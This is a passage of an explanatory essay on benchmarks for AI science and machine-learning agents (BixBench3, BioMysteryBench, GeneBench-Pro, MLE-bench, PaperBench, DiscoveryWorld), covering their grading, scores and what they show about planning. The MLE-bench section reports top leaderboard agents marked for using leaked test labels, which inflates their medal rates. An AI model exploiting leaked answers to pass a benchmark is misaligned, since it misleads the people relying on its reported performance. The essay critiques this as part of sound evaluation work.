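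BixBench-Verified-50 is now nearly saturated, meaning the best agents score about as high as the questions allow. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* reports that the company's agent, Axon, scored 92.0% in multiple-choice mode with a majority vote over five runs. Axon got five questions wrong in at least three of the runs. Mirror Physics traced three of these errors to flaws in the questions, and Axon answered all three correctly after small changes to the wording.

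Scores on the full benchmark have caught up too. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.4% for the agent Bioinfoysis, or 169 of the 205 questions in the current version. FutureHouse wrote in 2025 that saturating BixBench would be a major breakthrough for AI in science. Agents have become much better at analysing biological data since then. But some of the gain on the full set could come from learning which filters and adjustments the benchmark's analysts tended to use, and neither skill involves deciding what data to collect.

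### BixBench3: whole studies

Some of the people who built BixBench later built a much longer test, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), at the company Edison Scientific. Agents redo the computational work of 20 published studies from the raw data. Each task comes with 67 gigabytes of data on average, and the agent has up to 24 hours.

For each task, the agent has to produce between 4 and 14 files, which Koch and colleagues call artifacts. They form a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each file to the files computed from it. For example, one study looks at roundworms that lack the gene *TCER-1*. The agent processes two types of RNA data separately, measures how each changes when the gene is missing, and combines the results to find genes whose regulation changes in both. Of the 138 artifacts across the 20 tasks, 56 come directly from raw data, 44 are two steps away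 and 38 are three or more steps away.

A program grades each artifact against the one from the original study. For a table of gene activity, it computes

artifact score = F1(rows) × F1(columns) × agreement of the values.

F1 measures overlap, and it falls when the agent leaves out genes or samples or adds extra ones. An artifact passes if the product of the three factors, each at most 1, is at least 0.8. A table that scores 0.95 for rows, 1 for columns and 0.9 for values passes with 0.855, but one that scores 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 fails with 0.77. Koch and colleagues chose the cut-off by asking experts to rate whether 25 artifacts kept the same biological meaning as the originals. A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass.

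This type of grading only works if the agent uses the same methods as the original study, because a different but equally valid method would give different numbers and fail. The prompt therefore lists the tools, settings, comparisons and filtering rules to use, and the files to produce. Koch and colleagues say that BixBench3 doesn't test whether agents can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing.

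Of the 13 models tested in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and 695 model turns and cost $43. Newer models have done only slightly better. On the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.492.

The amount of data seems to affect these low scores more than the difficulty of keeping a long plan on track. Models averaged 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on tasks with more. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors build up over long chains of analysis, and on average only 24% of the artifacts three or more steps from the raw data passed. But 44% passed at two steps and only 30% at one step, so the pass rate doesn't simply fall as the chain gets longer.

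Many of the worst runs failed in basic ways. A language model that reviewed the records found that giving up too early was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and getting stuck in a loop was 2.2 times as common. Claude Opus 5 did well on most tasks but lost points on three because it formatted some files incorrectly. These are serious weaknesses in a research assistant, but they have little to do with choosing what to investigate.

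### Letting the agent choose the method

BixBench3 specifies which methods the agent should use so that its answers can be graded reliably. Two other benchmarks from 2026 let the agent choose its methods and ensure in other ways that each question has a definite answer.

The first is BioMysteryBench, which has 99 questions about real biological data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) explains that the answers are facts about the samples rather than a scientist's conclusions. For example, the agent gets gene-activity data from normal and altered cells and has to say which gene the experimenters disabled. In another question, the agent must name the virus that infected a patient, which a separate laboratory test has already identified. The agent can install software, download reference data from public databases and use any method,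 and it is graded only on its final answer.

This design also allows questions that people can't answer. Anthropic gave each question to as many as five experts, and at least one expert solved each of 76 questions. After four faulty questions were removed, 23 remained that no expert had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions that people could solve and 23.5% on the unsolved ones. The best model in the test, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 30% on the unsolved ones.

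Claude often recognised a pattern or a sequence from memory where the experts used a database or an algorithm. When it was unsure, it tried several methods and chose the answer most of them supported. Its successes were much less repeatable on the hard questions than on the human-solvable ones. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once in five attempts, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. A single correct answer to a hard question is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a repeatable method.

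OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro uses simulated data instead. In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) describe 129 problems, mostly in genetics, each with a realistic and messy dataset. The prompt specifies which quantity to estimate, and the agent must work out how. It may have to notice that some samples are mislabeled, decide which to exclude, choose a statistical model, and revise its approach when the results look odd. Koch and colleagues count between 3 and 13 interdependent decisions per problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports reviewers' estimates that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem.

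Since Li and Ho wrote the programs that generate the data, they can check that each problem has one defensible answer. They run plausible but wrong analyses and confirm that these give clearly different results. They also check that small differences in judgement, such as a slightly different but still reasonable quality threshold for excluding samples, don't change an agent's grade. This largely avoids the problem BixBench had with hidden choices.

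GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, its Pro version solved 31.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. Li and Ho describe failures in which a model notices a warning sign in the data but doesn't change its analysis to deal with it. For example, it might remark that two batches of samples differ suspiciously, then analyze them as one batch. Stronger models were only a little better at noticing such clues but much better at acting on them.

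Acting on surprising results is also an important part of experimental work. An agent that can't revise its analysis after seeing an unexpected plot is unlikely to change its next experiment after an unexpected measurement. A low score on GeneBench-Pro therefore suggests that an agent would plan experiments poorly, but a high score wouldn't show that it can plan them.

### Whether a long analysis requires planning

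On the five-level scale from the laboratory example, none of these benchmarks goes beyond level 3.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to decide | Level |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | The method and the code for a stated task | 2, with some use of 3 when the task is to train a model |
| BixBench and BixBench-Verified-50 | The processing steps needed to answer a stated question | 2, but close to 1 when the question names the calculation |
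| BixBench3 | How to get a prescribed analysis to run | 1 |
| BioMysteryBench | The whole route from data to answer, including which public databases to use | 2 |
| GeneBench-Pro | Which data to trust, which model to fit and when to revise | 2, in a demanding form |

ScienceAgentBench only partly reaches level 3 because the agent never sees its test score. The agent can set aside some of the training data and compare models on that, but it doesn't have to.

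There is a serious argument that this scale underrates the harder benchmarks, because analyses contain preparatory steps that resemble building an instrument. Raw sequencing data consist of millions of short fragments of genetic material, and a program has to work out where in the genome each fragment came from before anyone can ask which genes a drug switches on. This step can take hours and reveals nothing about the drug, so it is worth doing only for the analyses that follow.

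The choices also branch. A problem with 13 decisions and two options for each has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible analyses, and the agent may not find out that an early choice was wrong until much later. A good analyst presumably thinks ahead about where each choice will lead. More reasoning did help GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved fewer than 10% of the GeneBench-Pro problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 28.7% at its highest.

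An agent that has a 67-gigabyte dataset still has to run calculations to find out what is in it, and it can choose a calculation for what the result will reveal. If two explanations of a strange result predict different patterns in a plot, drawing that plot is very much like running an experiment. Choosing the plot for that reason would be planning in Yudkowsky's sense.

I find this convincing as a description of how a good analyst might work, but the benchmarks don't require it. The BixBench3 prompt lists the preparatory steps, and in the other benchmarks these steps are mostly standard practice, so a model can take them out of habit. BixBench3 does require some planning of computer time and disk space, since a dataset can take up 241 of the 500 gigabytes available, but this is planning how to carry out the work rather than what to find out.

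Low scores on problems with many steps don't show that the problems require lookahead. Suppose a problem has eight decisions, and an agent gets each one right 86% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all eight right in 0.86⁸, or about 30%, of its attempts, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. An agent that never looked ahead could score the same, and could raise its score by making each decision more carefully.

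Calculations are also quick, cheap and easy to repeat. An agent can run 20 one-minute checks in 20 minutes without having to decide which would be most informative. In the laboratory, where the bacteria need two days to grow, 20 experiments done one after another take 40 days. OpenAI estimates that running a model on a GeneBench-Pro problem costs several dollars, and Claude's approach on BioMysteryBench, trying several methods and comparing the answers, works because each attempt is quick and cheap. As in the eight-mechanism example, a generous budget makes it hard to tell an agent that chooses well from one that tries everything.

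Even an agent with unlimited computing power would face a limit that an experimenter doesn't. If D is the supplied data and f(D) is the result of any analysis of it, then

I(θ; f(D)) ≤ I(θ; D),

where θ is again the unknown and I(θ; D) is the average number of bits that D reveals about it. This is a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality. An analysis can bring out information that is in the data but can't add any. The survival records of the resistant strain can't separate pumps from an enzyme, so for that question the right-hand side is zero, however long the agent analyses them.

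BioMysteryBench comes closest to letting an agent get around this limit, because the agent can download data that weren't in the original files and choose which databases to search for evidence. But it can only find measurements that have already been published. It can't request another sample from the infected patient or a second experiment on the altered cells.

GeneBench-Pro has this restriction by design. Li and Ho require the supplied files to support exactly one defensible answer, because otherwise they couldn't grade it. OpenAI says that good judgement includes knowing which questions the data can support, but here the data always support the question in the prompt, so an agent never has a reason to reply that the data aren't good enough and that somebody should measure something else. In the original BixBench, an agent could choose "insufficient information", but doing so only lowered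 its score. For the survival records, "insufficient information" would be the correct answer, and the useful next step would be to ask for the pump-blocker.

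## Benchmarks of machine-learning work: MLE-bench and PaperBench

In machine learning, an agent can run real experiments entirely on a computer. If nobody has trained a particular network on a particular set of photographs, training it and measuring its accuracy gives an observation that wasn't in the supplied files. MLE-bench and PaperBench both let agents run such experiments for hours, whereas agents in BixBench can only analyse existing measurements. But the purpose of the experiments is fixed in advance. In MLE-bench it is to raise a single score, and in PaperBench it is to repeat experiments that other researchers chose.

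### MLE-bench: competing for medals

The website Kaggle hosts competitions in which people try to build the predictive model with the best score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past competitions into tasks for agents, such as predicting how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

The agent gets the competition's description, the training data and the formula for the score. It has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), then submits predictions for a test set whose answers it hasn't seen. A tool checks whether the submission has the right format but doesn't show its score. To estimate its score, the agent therefore has to set aside some of the training data as validation data.

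The grader places the result on the leaderboard of the original human competition and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules. With 2,000 teams, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5% and gold to roughly the top 14 teams. With fewer than 250 teams, finishing in the top 40% is enough for bronze. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Chan and colleagues also sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 easiest, at under two hours each, make up MLE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run.

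In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. With eight independent attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of the competitions. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24.

These agents paid little attention to their computing resources. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run, and some crashed the machine by filling its memory. GPT-4o won medals at about the same rate with no GPU, one GPU or two, and Chan and colleagues saw no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. So in 2024 an agent could win some medals with hardly any planning of its time or equipment.

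Recall from training data doesn't seem to explain those early scores. When Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, GPT-4o scored 8.4%, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions. They point out that this may not hold for later models, which may have seen far more discussion of the winning solutions.

### How AIDE looks for a better program

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe a scaffold that treats machine-learning work as a search for the program with the highest score. It goes through these steps:

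1. Draft. The language model writes a short plan and a complete program that trains a predictor, estimates its score on validation data and saves predictions. The scaffold repeats this until it has a set number of different drafts.
2. Score. The scaffold runs each program and stores it with its score in a tree, where a branch connects each program to the one it came from.
3. Debug. If a program crashes, the model reads the error log and tries to repair it, up to a set number of times.
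4. Improve. Otherwise, the scaffold usually takes the best working program so far and asks the model for exactly one change, such as a different training method.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, then submit the program with the best score.

Suppose the task is to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, and two drafts score 0.91 and 0.94. The scaffold selects the second, and the model revises it to add rotated copies of the photographs, which raises the score to 0.96. The model then tries a larger network, and the score falls to 0.95. The program that scored 0.95 stays in the tree, but the next change starts from the one that scored 0.96.

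A fixed rule in the scaffold determines which program to work on, and the language model chooses only the change. Jiang and colleagues designed it this way to evaluate each program independently instead of treating the work as one long series of decisions. This keeps the search simple, but the scaffold doesn't reward a step whose benefit appears only later. Perhaps the larger network would have reached 0.98 with slower training, just as testing one of two genes can be useless until somebody tests the other. AIDE would find the combination only if the model proposed both changes at once, or if it tried slower training first and that didn't hurt the score.

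Making one change at a time shows what each change did. But the scaffold requires this, so a run that does it isn't evidence that the model knows how to design a controlled experiment. The model may well predict the effect of a change before suggesting it, but the score doesn't show whether it did or just suggested something that usually works.

### From 17% to 78%, with leaked answers

By February 2026, the top entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard, an agent called Disarray that combines four language models, had reached 77.8%. The leaderboard marks it for known leakage, meaning its developers acknowledged that it uses leaked test labels. LoongFlow, in second place with 62.7%, has the same mark. The best entries without this mark, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both have 61.3%.

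The benchmark's maintainers have listed four competitions with leaks. In one, the agent predicts whether an online request for free pizza will succeed, and the data include a field for the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. Four competitions out of 75 can add at most 5.3 points to a score, while Disarray leads the best unmarked entries by 16.4. Either most of its lead comes from something else or there are leaks that nobody has listed. The lack of a mark is also weak evidence that an entry is clean, since developers have to notice a leak and report it. The maintainers have postponed the fixes to a second version so that existing scores remain comparable.

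Later agents have scored well above 61%. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 competitions, or 76.0%, and also compiles other developers' published results.

| Agent | Competitions with a medal | Time limit | Marked for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | 24 hours | Yes |
| Pro² Agent | 76.0% | 48 hours | Not on the February leaderboard |
| ScienceFlow | 70.2% | 24 hours | Not on the February leaderboard |
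| MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% | 12 hours | Not on the February leaderboard |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 12 hours | No |
| AIDE with o1-preview (2024) | 16.9% | 24 hours | No |

Agents have become much better at this work, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better language models. Pro² Agent had twice the standard time, some of the others had faster GPUs than the 2024 agents, and the scaffolds differ too. *MARS* (2026) ran AIDE on the 15 hardest competitions and found that replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised its medal rate only from 15.6% to 17.8%. On the same competitions, the Leeroo scaffold reached 40.0% using mainly Gemini 3 Pro. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds.

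An agent can also score higher because it has practised. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) stores skills from its runs for reuse. It won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions on a first pass, and in 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it built up these skills. Because the gain comes from remembering what worked, the agent may be no better at working out what to try on an unfamiliar problem.

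Medals are also a crude measure. In the real cactus competition, 150 teams share a perfect score, so only a perfect score wins gold. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that a score of 0.99996 beats about 88% of the teams but wins no medal. On its 17 tasks, AIDE won gold twice as often as a rival method, Fusion, but Fusion's average position on the human leaderboards was 10.4 percentile points higher. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored runs from eight benchmarks and concluded that much of the apparent saturation comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. Two agents with the same medal rate may therefore use their time quite differently, and the main score would not show it.

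### Whether cleverer search wins more medals

If planning mattered a great deal in MLE-bench, we might expect a scaffold with a more sophisticated search to beat AIDE's simple rule. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested this on the Lite competitions by separating an agent's search policy, which chooses which existing program to work on, from its operators, which are the prompts that get the model to draft, repair, improve or combine programs.

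They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with tree search or with evolution, which breeds new programs from the better ones in a population. Neither change helped. They then wrote new operators that prompt the model for simple ideas first and more complex ones later, and show it only the most relevant earlier attempts. Under the same greedy policy, the new operators raised the medal rate from just under 40% to 45.5%. Adding tree search brought it to about 47%. Overall, they report an improvement from 39.6% to 47.7%, most of which came from better prompts for editing programs.

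It would be easy to conclude that looking ahead is useless in MLE-bench, but neither policy looks ahead. Tree search is famous from chess and Go programs, which simulate how a game might continue. Toledo and colleagues left that part out. Their version moves down the tree by choosing the program v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c √(log N(u) / N(v)).

Q(v) is the average score of the program and its descendants, N(v) counts the visits to it, and N(u) counts the visits to its parent. The second term favours programs that the search has visited less often, and c sets how strongly. With c at zero, the search follows the best average. The formula uses only visit counts and scores that the agent has already seen. It can send the agent back to a program that currently looks worse, which greedy search won't do. But it includes no prediction of what the agent will learn there, so the study compares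 two kinds of hill-climbing.

In another experiment, Toledo and colleagues removed AIDE's memory, the running summary of earlier designs and scores that the model normally sees, and the medal rate hardly changed. An experimenter who was learning from a series of results should do much worse without a record of them, but AIDE mostly needed to know which program was currently best.

The agents also had trouble recognising their best work. If they had submitted the program that did best on the test set in each attempt, they would have won medals in a share of attempts 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Some of the programs scored well on the validation data only by luck.

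*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise also undermines the earlier result about search policies, since a better search policy can't help much if the scores guiding it are unreliable. Its system fixes one split of the data for the whole run and hides the validation answers from the agent. This raised the system's average percentile on the human leaderboards from 56.8 to 71.8 after 24 hours on a set of 30 competitions. After 72 hours, the version without the fixed split had made no further progress, while the full system had reached 76.0.

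With reliable scores, the search policy did make a difference. When the agents started every program from scratch and the system kept the best one, it averaged 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72. With evolution, it averaged 71.8 and 76.0, which is good evidence that building on earlier results helps. The rule for choosing which program to build on still uses only the programs' current ranks. In a population of ten, it would pick the best program about 45% of the time and the second best about 27%. A version with a newer model reached 81.5, so an agent can beat most human competitors using a search policy that takes no account of what will happen after the next change.

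*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison, because all six of its agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing and running code. Each agent had 100 experiments to improve an existing method on each of 18 research tasks. A hill-climber, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, had an average improvement of 0.192 on a common scale. The most elaborate tree search had 0.193, and the agent closest to the chess-style method came last.

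Despite the near-tie overall, the hill-climber did well on tasks where small changes often helped and got stuck on tasks where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that climbs greedily until it stops improving and only then explores several branches, and it beat all six. They call this result initial support for their explanation, which seems fair with 18 tasks. Their explanation also agrees with the mathematics of experiment choice, where greedy selection is nearly as good as planning unless the useful steps are worth little on their own.

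None of these studies measures the planning that may go on inside the language model. When a model suggests a larger network with slower training, it might be predicting how the two will interact or repeating a combination from thousands of published solutions. *MLE-World* trains a model to predict how machine-learning experiments will turn out, which makes the first possibility more concrete, since a system with good predictions could skip experiments that are likely to fail. But skipping failures to score higher is different from running an experiment to find out why something fails. Some scaffolds build in experiments of that kind. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the agent MLE-STAR removes parts of a program to see which matter and uses the results to decide what to refine. In this case too, the scaffold's designers chose the experiment.

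### PaperBench: experiments that the paper has already chosen

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce, from scratch, 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent may search the web but may not use the original researchers' code. It submits a program meant to run all the experiments, and the graders run it on a fresh machine so that the agent can't simply type in the expected numbers.

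For each paper, Starace and colleagues worked with one of its authors to write a rubric, which breaks the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items that a grader can pass or fail. They are of three types:

- Code development items check whether the code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution items check whether a particular experiment ran.
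- Result match items check whether the outcome agrees with the paper.

Each requirement has a weight. A passed item scores 1 and a failed item scores 0, and every larger requirement gets the weighted average of the parts below it:

score = Σ (weight × score of part) / Σ weight.

Take an invented paper that claims an image classifier gets better when one removes mislabelled photographs from its training data. Its rubric has two main parts. The first, with weight 1, covers the method and contains two code items, which the agent passes. The second, with weight 2, covers the comparison between the old and new classifiers. It has a code item with weight 1, an execution item with weight 1 and a result item with weight 2. The agent writes the comparison and runs it, but the new classifier turns out no better than the old one. The second part therefore scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the whole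 replication scores

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 ≈ 67%.

So an agent can get two thirds of the marks without reproducing the paper's only finding. This is a reasonable way to reward partial work, but it makes a high score better evidence that an agent can write and run code than that it can reproduce scientific results.

Grading one attempt takes a human expert tens of hours, so a language model does most of the grading. Starace and colleagues compared several models with human graders on five partial replications. They chose o3-mini, whose grades matched the humans' on 83% of items at a cost of about $66 per attempt. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed items, was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. Errors on single items partly cancel out over hundreds of items, unless the model consistently passes too many or too few.

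The best agent in the main experiment, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one attempted four of the papers. On the three papers with full results, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The humans were allowed to use AI assistants, so their scores don't measure unaided human performance.

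Most of the models often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues tried a scaffold that removes the option of stopping and prompts the model to work piece by piece. It raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 added less than two points. On the papers that people also attempted, o1 was ahead at first, but it gained little after the first hour and fell behind them after about a day.

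Starace and colleagues conclude that the models could write plans with many steps but failed to carry them out, and that none of them worked out how best to use the limited time. The jump in o1's score supports part of this, since much of the model's early failure came from stopping too soon, which a change of prompt could fix. Its lack of progress after the first hour is better evidence of weak planning, though an agent that can't find its own bugs would also stop improving.

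### Code-Dev: the version without experiments

A full run costs about $400 per paper for o1 before grading, so Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code development items and doesn't run the submitted code. On the invented rubric above, the same submission would score 100% instead of 67%, because all of its failures are in the results.

On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. The two scores are only weakly correlated (0.48). Other researchers have adopted Code-Dev, the cheaper version. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses part of it and limits each agent to an hour, since more time had made little difference.

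This matters for the scores that developers reported in 2026, which include 63.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. If these scores are for the full benchmark, both models did much better than the human researchers. If they are for Code-Dev, they should be compared with o1's 43.4%, and the human score isn't comparable. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results, in which the full score is 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus 5 points. By that formula, 63.5% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 34% on the full benchmark, and 93.0% to about 47%. These estimates are very rough because the line was fitted to one old model, but they show how much the version matters. Even a high Code-Dev score is not evidence that an agent can run or plan an experiment.

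Newer models may also have an advantage over the 2025 models, because they may have learned during training from the original researchers' code, most of which is online. The ban on looking up that code during the test doesn't prevent this.

### Whether working to a deadline is planning

The best argument for counting these benchmarks as tests of planning concerns how an agent uses its time. Suppose an agent in MLE-bench needs four hours to train each model, mostly because the computer keeps reloading large images. In 24 hours it can train six models. If it first spends three hours converting the images to a format that loads faster, and each model then takes one hour, it can train 21. The agent learns nothing from the conversion about which model is best, so the conversion is worth doing only for the experiments that follow. Building the instrument in the eight-mechanism example is the same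 kind of step.

When a competition's models are slow to train, an agent can't try everything. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working through one program at a time can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day in such competitions. An agent with three attempts has reason to run a small trial on a tenth of the data before committing eight hours to the full version.

Their results suggest that this kind of preparation helps most when time is short. In one version of their system, the model wrote each new program in a single step, while in the other it could first examine the data, run small experiments and fix errors. The second version led by 5.5 points in average percentile after three hours, 3.2 after 24 and 2.3 after 72. The shrinking lead fits the pattern in the simpler problems, where a large budget lets a poor planner catch up. Because the second version could also fix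 its own bugs, its lead doesn't measure planning alone.

I would count a deliberate decision to convert the images as consequentialist planning, because the agent would be choosing it for its predicted effects on later experiments.

But the medal rate doesn't show whether an agent made that decision. Converting images is common advice on Kaggle, so an agent may do it out of habit. Agents in 2024 also won medals while ignoring the time limit.

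The fixed goal also makes the experiments easier to choose. An MLE-bench agent gets a score after every attempt and only has to raise it, which puts the benchmark at level 3 of the laboratory example. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real research often lacks a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and the right measure is part of the work. A newer benchmark, FrontierML from Synthetic Sciences, leaves more of this work to agents. The news site Radar Digital, in *FrontierML* (2026), reports that it has 25 research challenges and gives agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

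PaperBench leaves the agent even less to choose, because the paper it must replicate gives the question, the experiments and the expected results. An agent that trains the two classifiers already knows which one should do better, so if the paper's account is taken as given, the experiment has almost no expected information gain about the science. The agent can still discover whether its own code is right. If its new classifier turns out no better, the cause might be a bug, an unsuitable learning rate or a detail missing from the paper, and a good engineer would look for a test that distinguishes these explanations. Choosing that test is a real choice of experiment, at level 4, and it probably matters most for the result match items.

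The rubric gives no credit for making that choice well. An agent that finds the bug with one test gets the same marks as an agent that rewrites the program ten times until the results match. The agent must also divide its time among the paper's experiments, and the weights reward it for doing the important ones first. But it can't see the weights, and a simple rule, such as following the order of the paper's main claims, would capture much of the benefit.

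## DiscoveryWorld: choosing experiments in a simulated world

In DiscoveryWorld, an agent gets a problem and some instruments and has to decide what to measure, whereas an agent working on PaperBench knows which experiments to run before it writes any code. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DISCOVERYWORLD*, present it as the first virtual environment for testing complete cycles of discovery, from forming a hypothesis to acting on the conclusion. Agents have to gather their own evidence, but they can solve many of the tasks by measuring everything, or by trying something and adjusting it, and they can finish some without discovering anything.

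### The colony on Planet X

Jansen and colleagues chose a simulation because real experiments cost too much for routine testing, and because people who build an agent for one real laboratory tend to focus on that laboratory's details. The simulated world is a settlement on the fictional Planet X, laid out on a 32-by-32 grid. Its objects have properties such as density, temperature and radioactivity, many of which the agent can measure. At each step the agent receives a text list of nearby objects, a picture, or both, and picks one action. There are 14 kinds of action, including moving, talking, picking something up and using one object on another, such as a spectrometer on soil. Because language models are bad at navigating, agents also get two teleport actions.

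DiscoveryWorld has eight themes, each with an Easy, a Normal and a Challenge version, for a total of 24 tasks. In one theme, the agent works out from protein levels which animal species migrated from an island. In the others, it mixes a rust remover, dates artefacts, tunes a reactor, grows plants, traces an illness, launches a rocket or translates an unknown language. Jansen and colleagues wanted this variety so that developers would build agents with general discovery skills instead of agents that solve only one problem.

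A random seed sets the details of each task, such as which species is the migrant, so an agent can't look up the answer. The official benchmark uses five seeds per task, for a total of 120 instances. The planet still works enough like Earth for scientific knowledge to help. Jansen and colleagues contrast this with game worlds, where a good scientific choice often brings no reward.

### Tracing an illness

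In the theme called Space Sick, some colonists become mildly ill after eating local food. The agent has to find out why and put a stop to it. The cause is mould. A successful run of the Normal version might go like this:

1. The agent talks to colonists and reads their posts on a message board. It learns that the illness follows some meals but not others.
2. It picks up several foods and carries them to the instruments together. Carrying them reveals nothing about the illness, but it saves a trip for each later measurement.
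3. It measures the samples. Some are slightly radioactive, and an instrument shows mould on some. Both are possible causes.
4. It chooses an experiment that separates them. Cooking makes mouldy food safe but wouldn't remove radioactivity, so the agent cooks food from a suspect batch and sees whether the people who eat it stay well.
5. They do. The agent arranges for colonists to get safe food and states that mould was the cause.

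Step 4 requires the agent to choose an experiment, which corresponds to level 4 in the laboratory example. Jansen and colleagues added the radioactive food as a distractor to make agents revise their first explanation.

Because the illness is only occasional, one meal settles little. Suppose mould and radioactivity are equally likely causes, and contaminated food makes a person ill half the time. If radioactivity is to blame, a cooked meal still causes illness half the time, and if mould is to blame, it never does. The person stays well with probability 3/4, which raises the probability of mould to 2/3 and leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain of the meal is

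1 − (3/4 × 0.918) ≈ 0.31 bits.

After four people in a row stay well, the probability of mould is 16/17, or about 94%.

Preparation is worthwhile because the task needs repeated trials, and an agent can run out of suspect food before it has an answer. In RSI-Bench's *Improve a Scientific Discovery Agent* challenge, an AI agent rewrites the scaffold that guides a fixed, unnamed model through Space Sick and the chemistry theme. One rewritten scaffold set a farmer planting and a chef collecting food before the original stock ran out, which helps only in later experiments. The average score rose slightly, from 0.558 to 0.564, while repeated runs of a single scaffold in the challenge varied by about 0.07 to 0.09. So the task gives agents opportunities to plan ahead, but the score is a poor measure of whether they took them.

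### Three scores

DiscoveryWorld scores each run in three ways, so that developers can see partial progress and tell whether an agent that solved a problem also understood it. The Reactor Lab theme shows how the three scores differ. The agent has several crystals and must tune a reactor to the resonance frequency of each one. It knows the frequencies of some crystals and has to work out the others from a physical property, which could be density, temperature, radioactivity, size or spectrum.

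Task completion is scored as pass or fail, and here the agent passes if the reactor works. The score shows whether the agent reached the goal, but not how.

The procedure score gives points for relevant actions, such as picking up the crystals, using each of the five instruments on at least one crystal, and setting the right frequency. It comes closest to a record of the agent's experiments, but it doesn't measure why the agent ran them. It can also reward poor choices of experiment. An agent that identifies the right property after two instruments and stops measuring loses the three points for the unused instruments, while an agent that tries everything gets full marks.

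To assign the knowledge score, a person or a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's explanation. For one Reactor Lab instance, the grader checks whether the agent stated that frequency depends on density, and whether it gave the formula 96 × density + 102. This distinguishes an agent that found the rule from one that found a working frequency by chance. It doesn't show whether the agent chose its measurements well.

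### GPT-4o and the human scientists

Jansen and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds in 2024. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and an action at each step. In Plan-and-Execute, it writes one step of a plan, a ReAct agent carries that step out, and the model then writes the next. Hypothesizer keeps a list of hypotheses and measurements and updates it after every action. The agents had up to 100 steps on Easy tasks and 1,000 on the others, with a limit of $125 per task.

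For comparison, 11 scientists with a master's degree or doctorate attempted the Normal and Challenge tasks, with up to an hour for each. They skipped the Easy versions, which might have given away answers to the harder ones. The table gives the average completion score, then the knowledge score.

| | Easy | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38% / 25% | 18% / 14% | 18% / 10% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 18% / 11% | 18% / 2% | 15% / 1% |
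| Hypothesizer | 28% / 34% | 23% / 19% | 8% / 8% |
| Human scientists | not tested | 76% / 65% | 56% / 44% |

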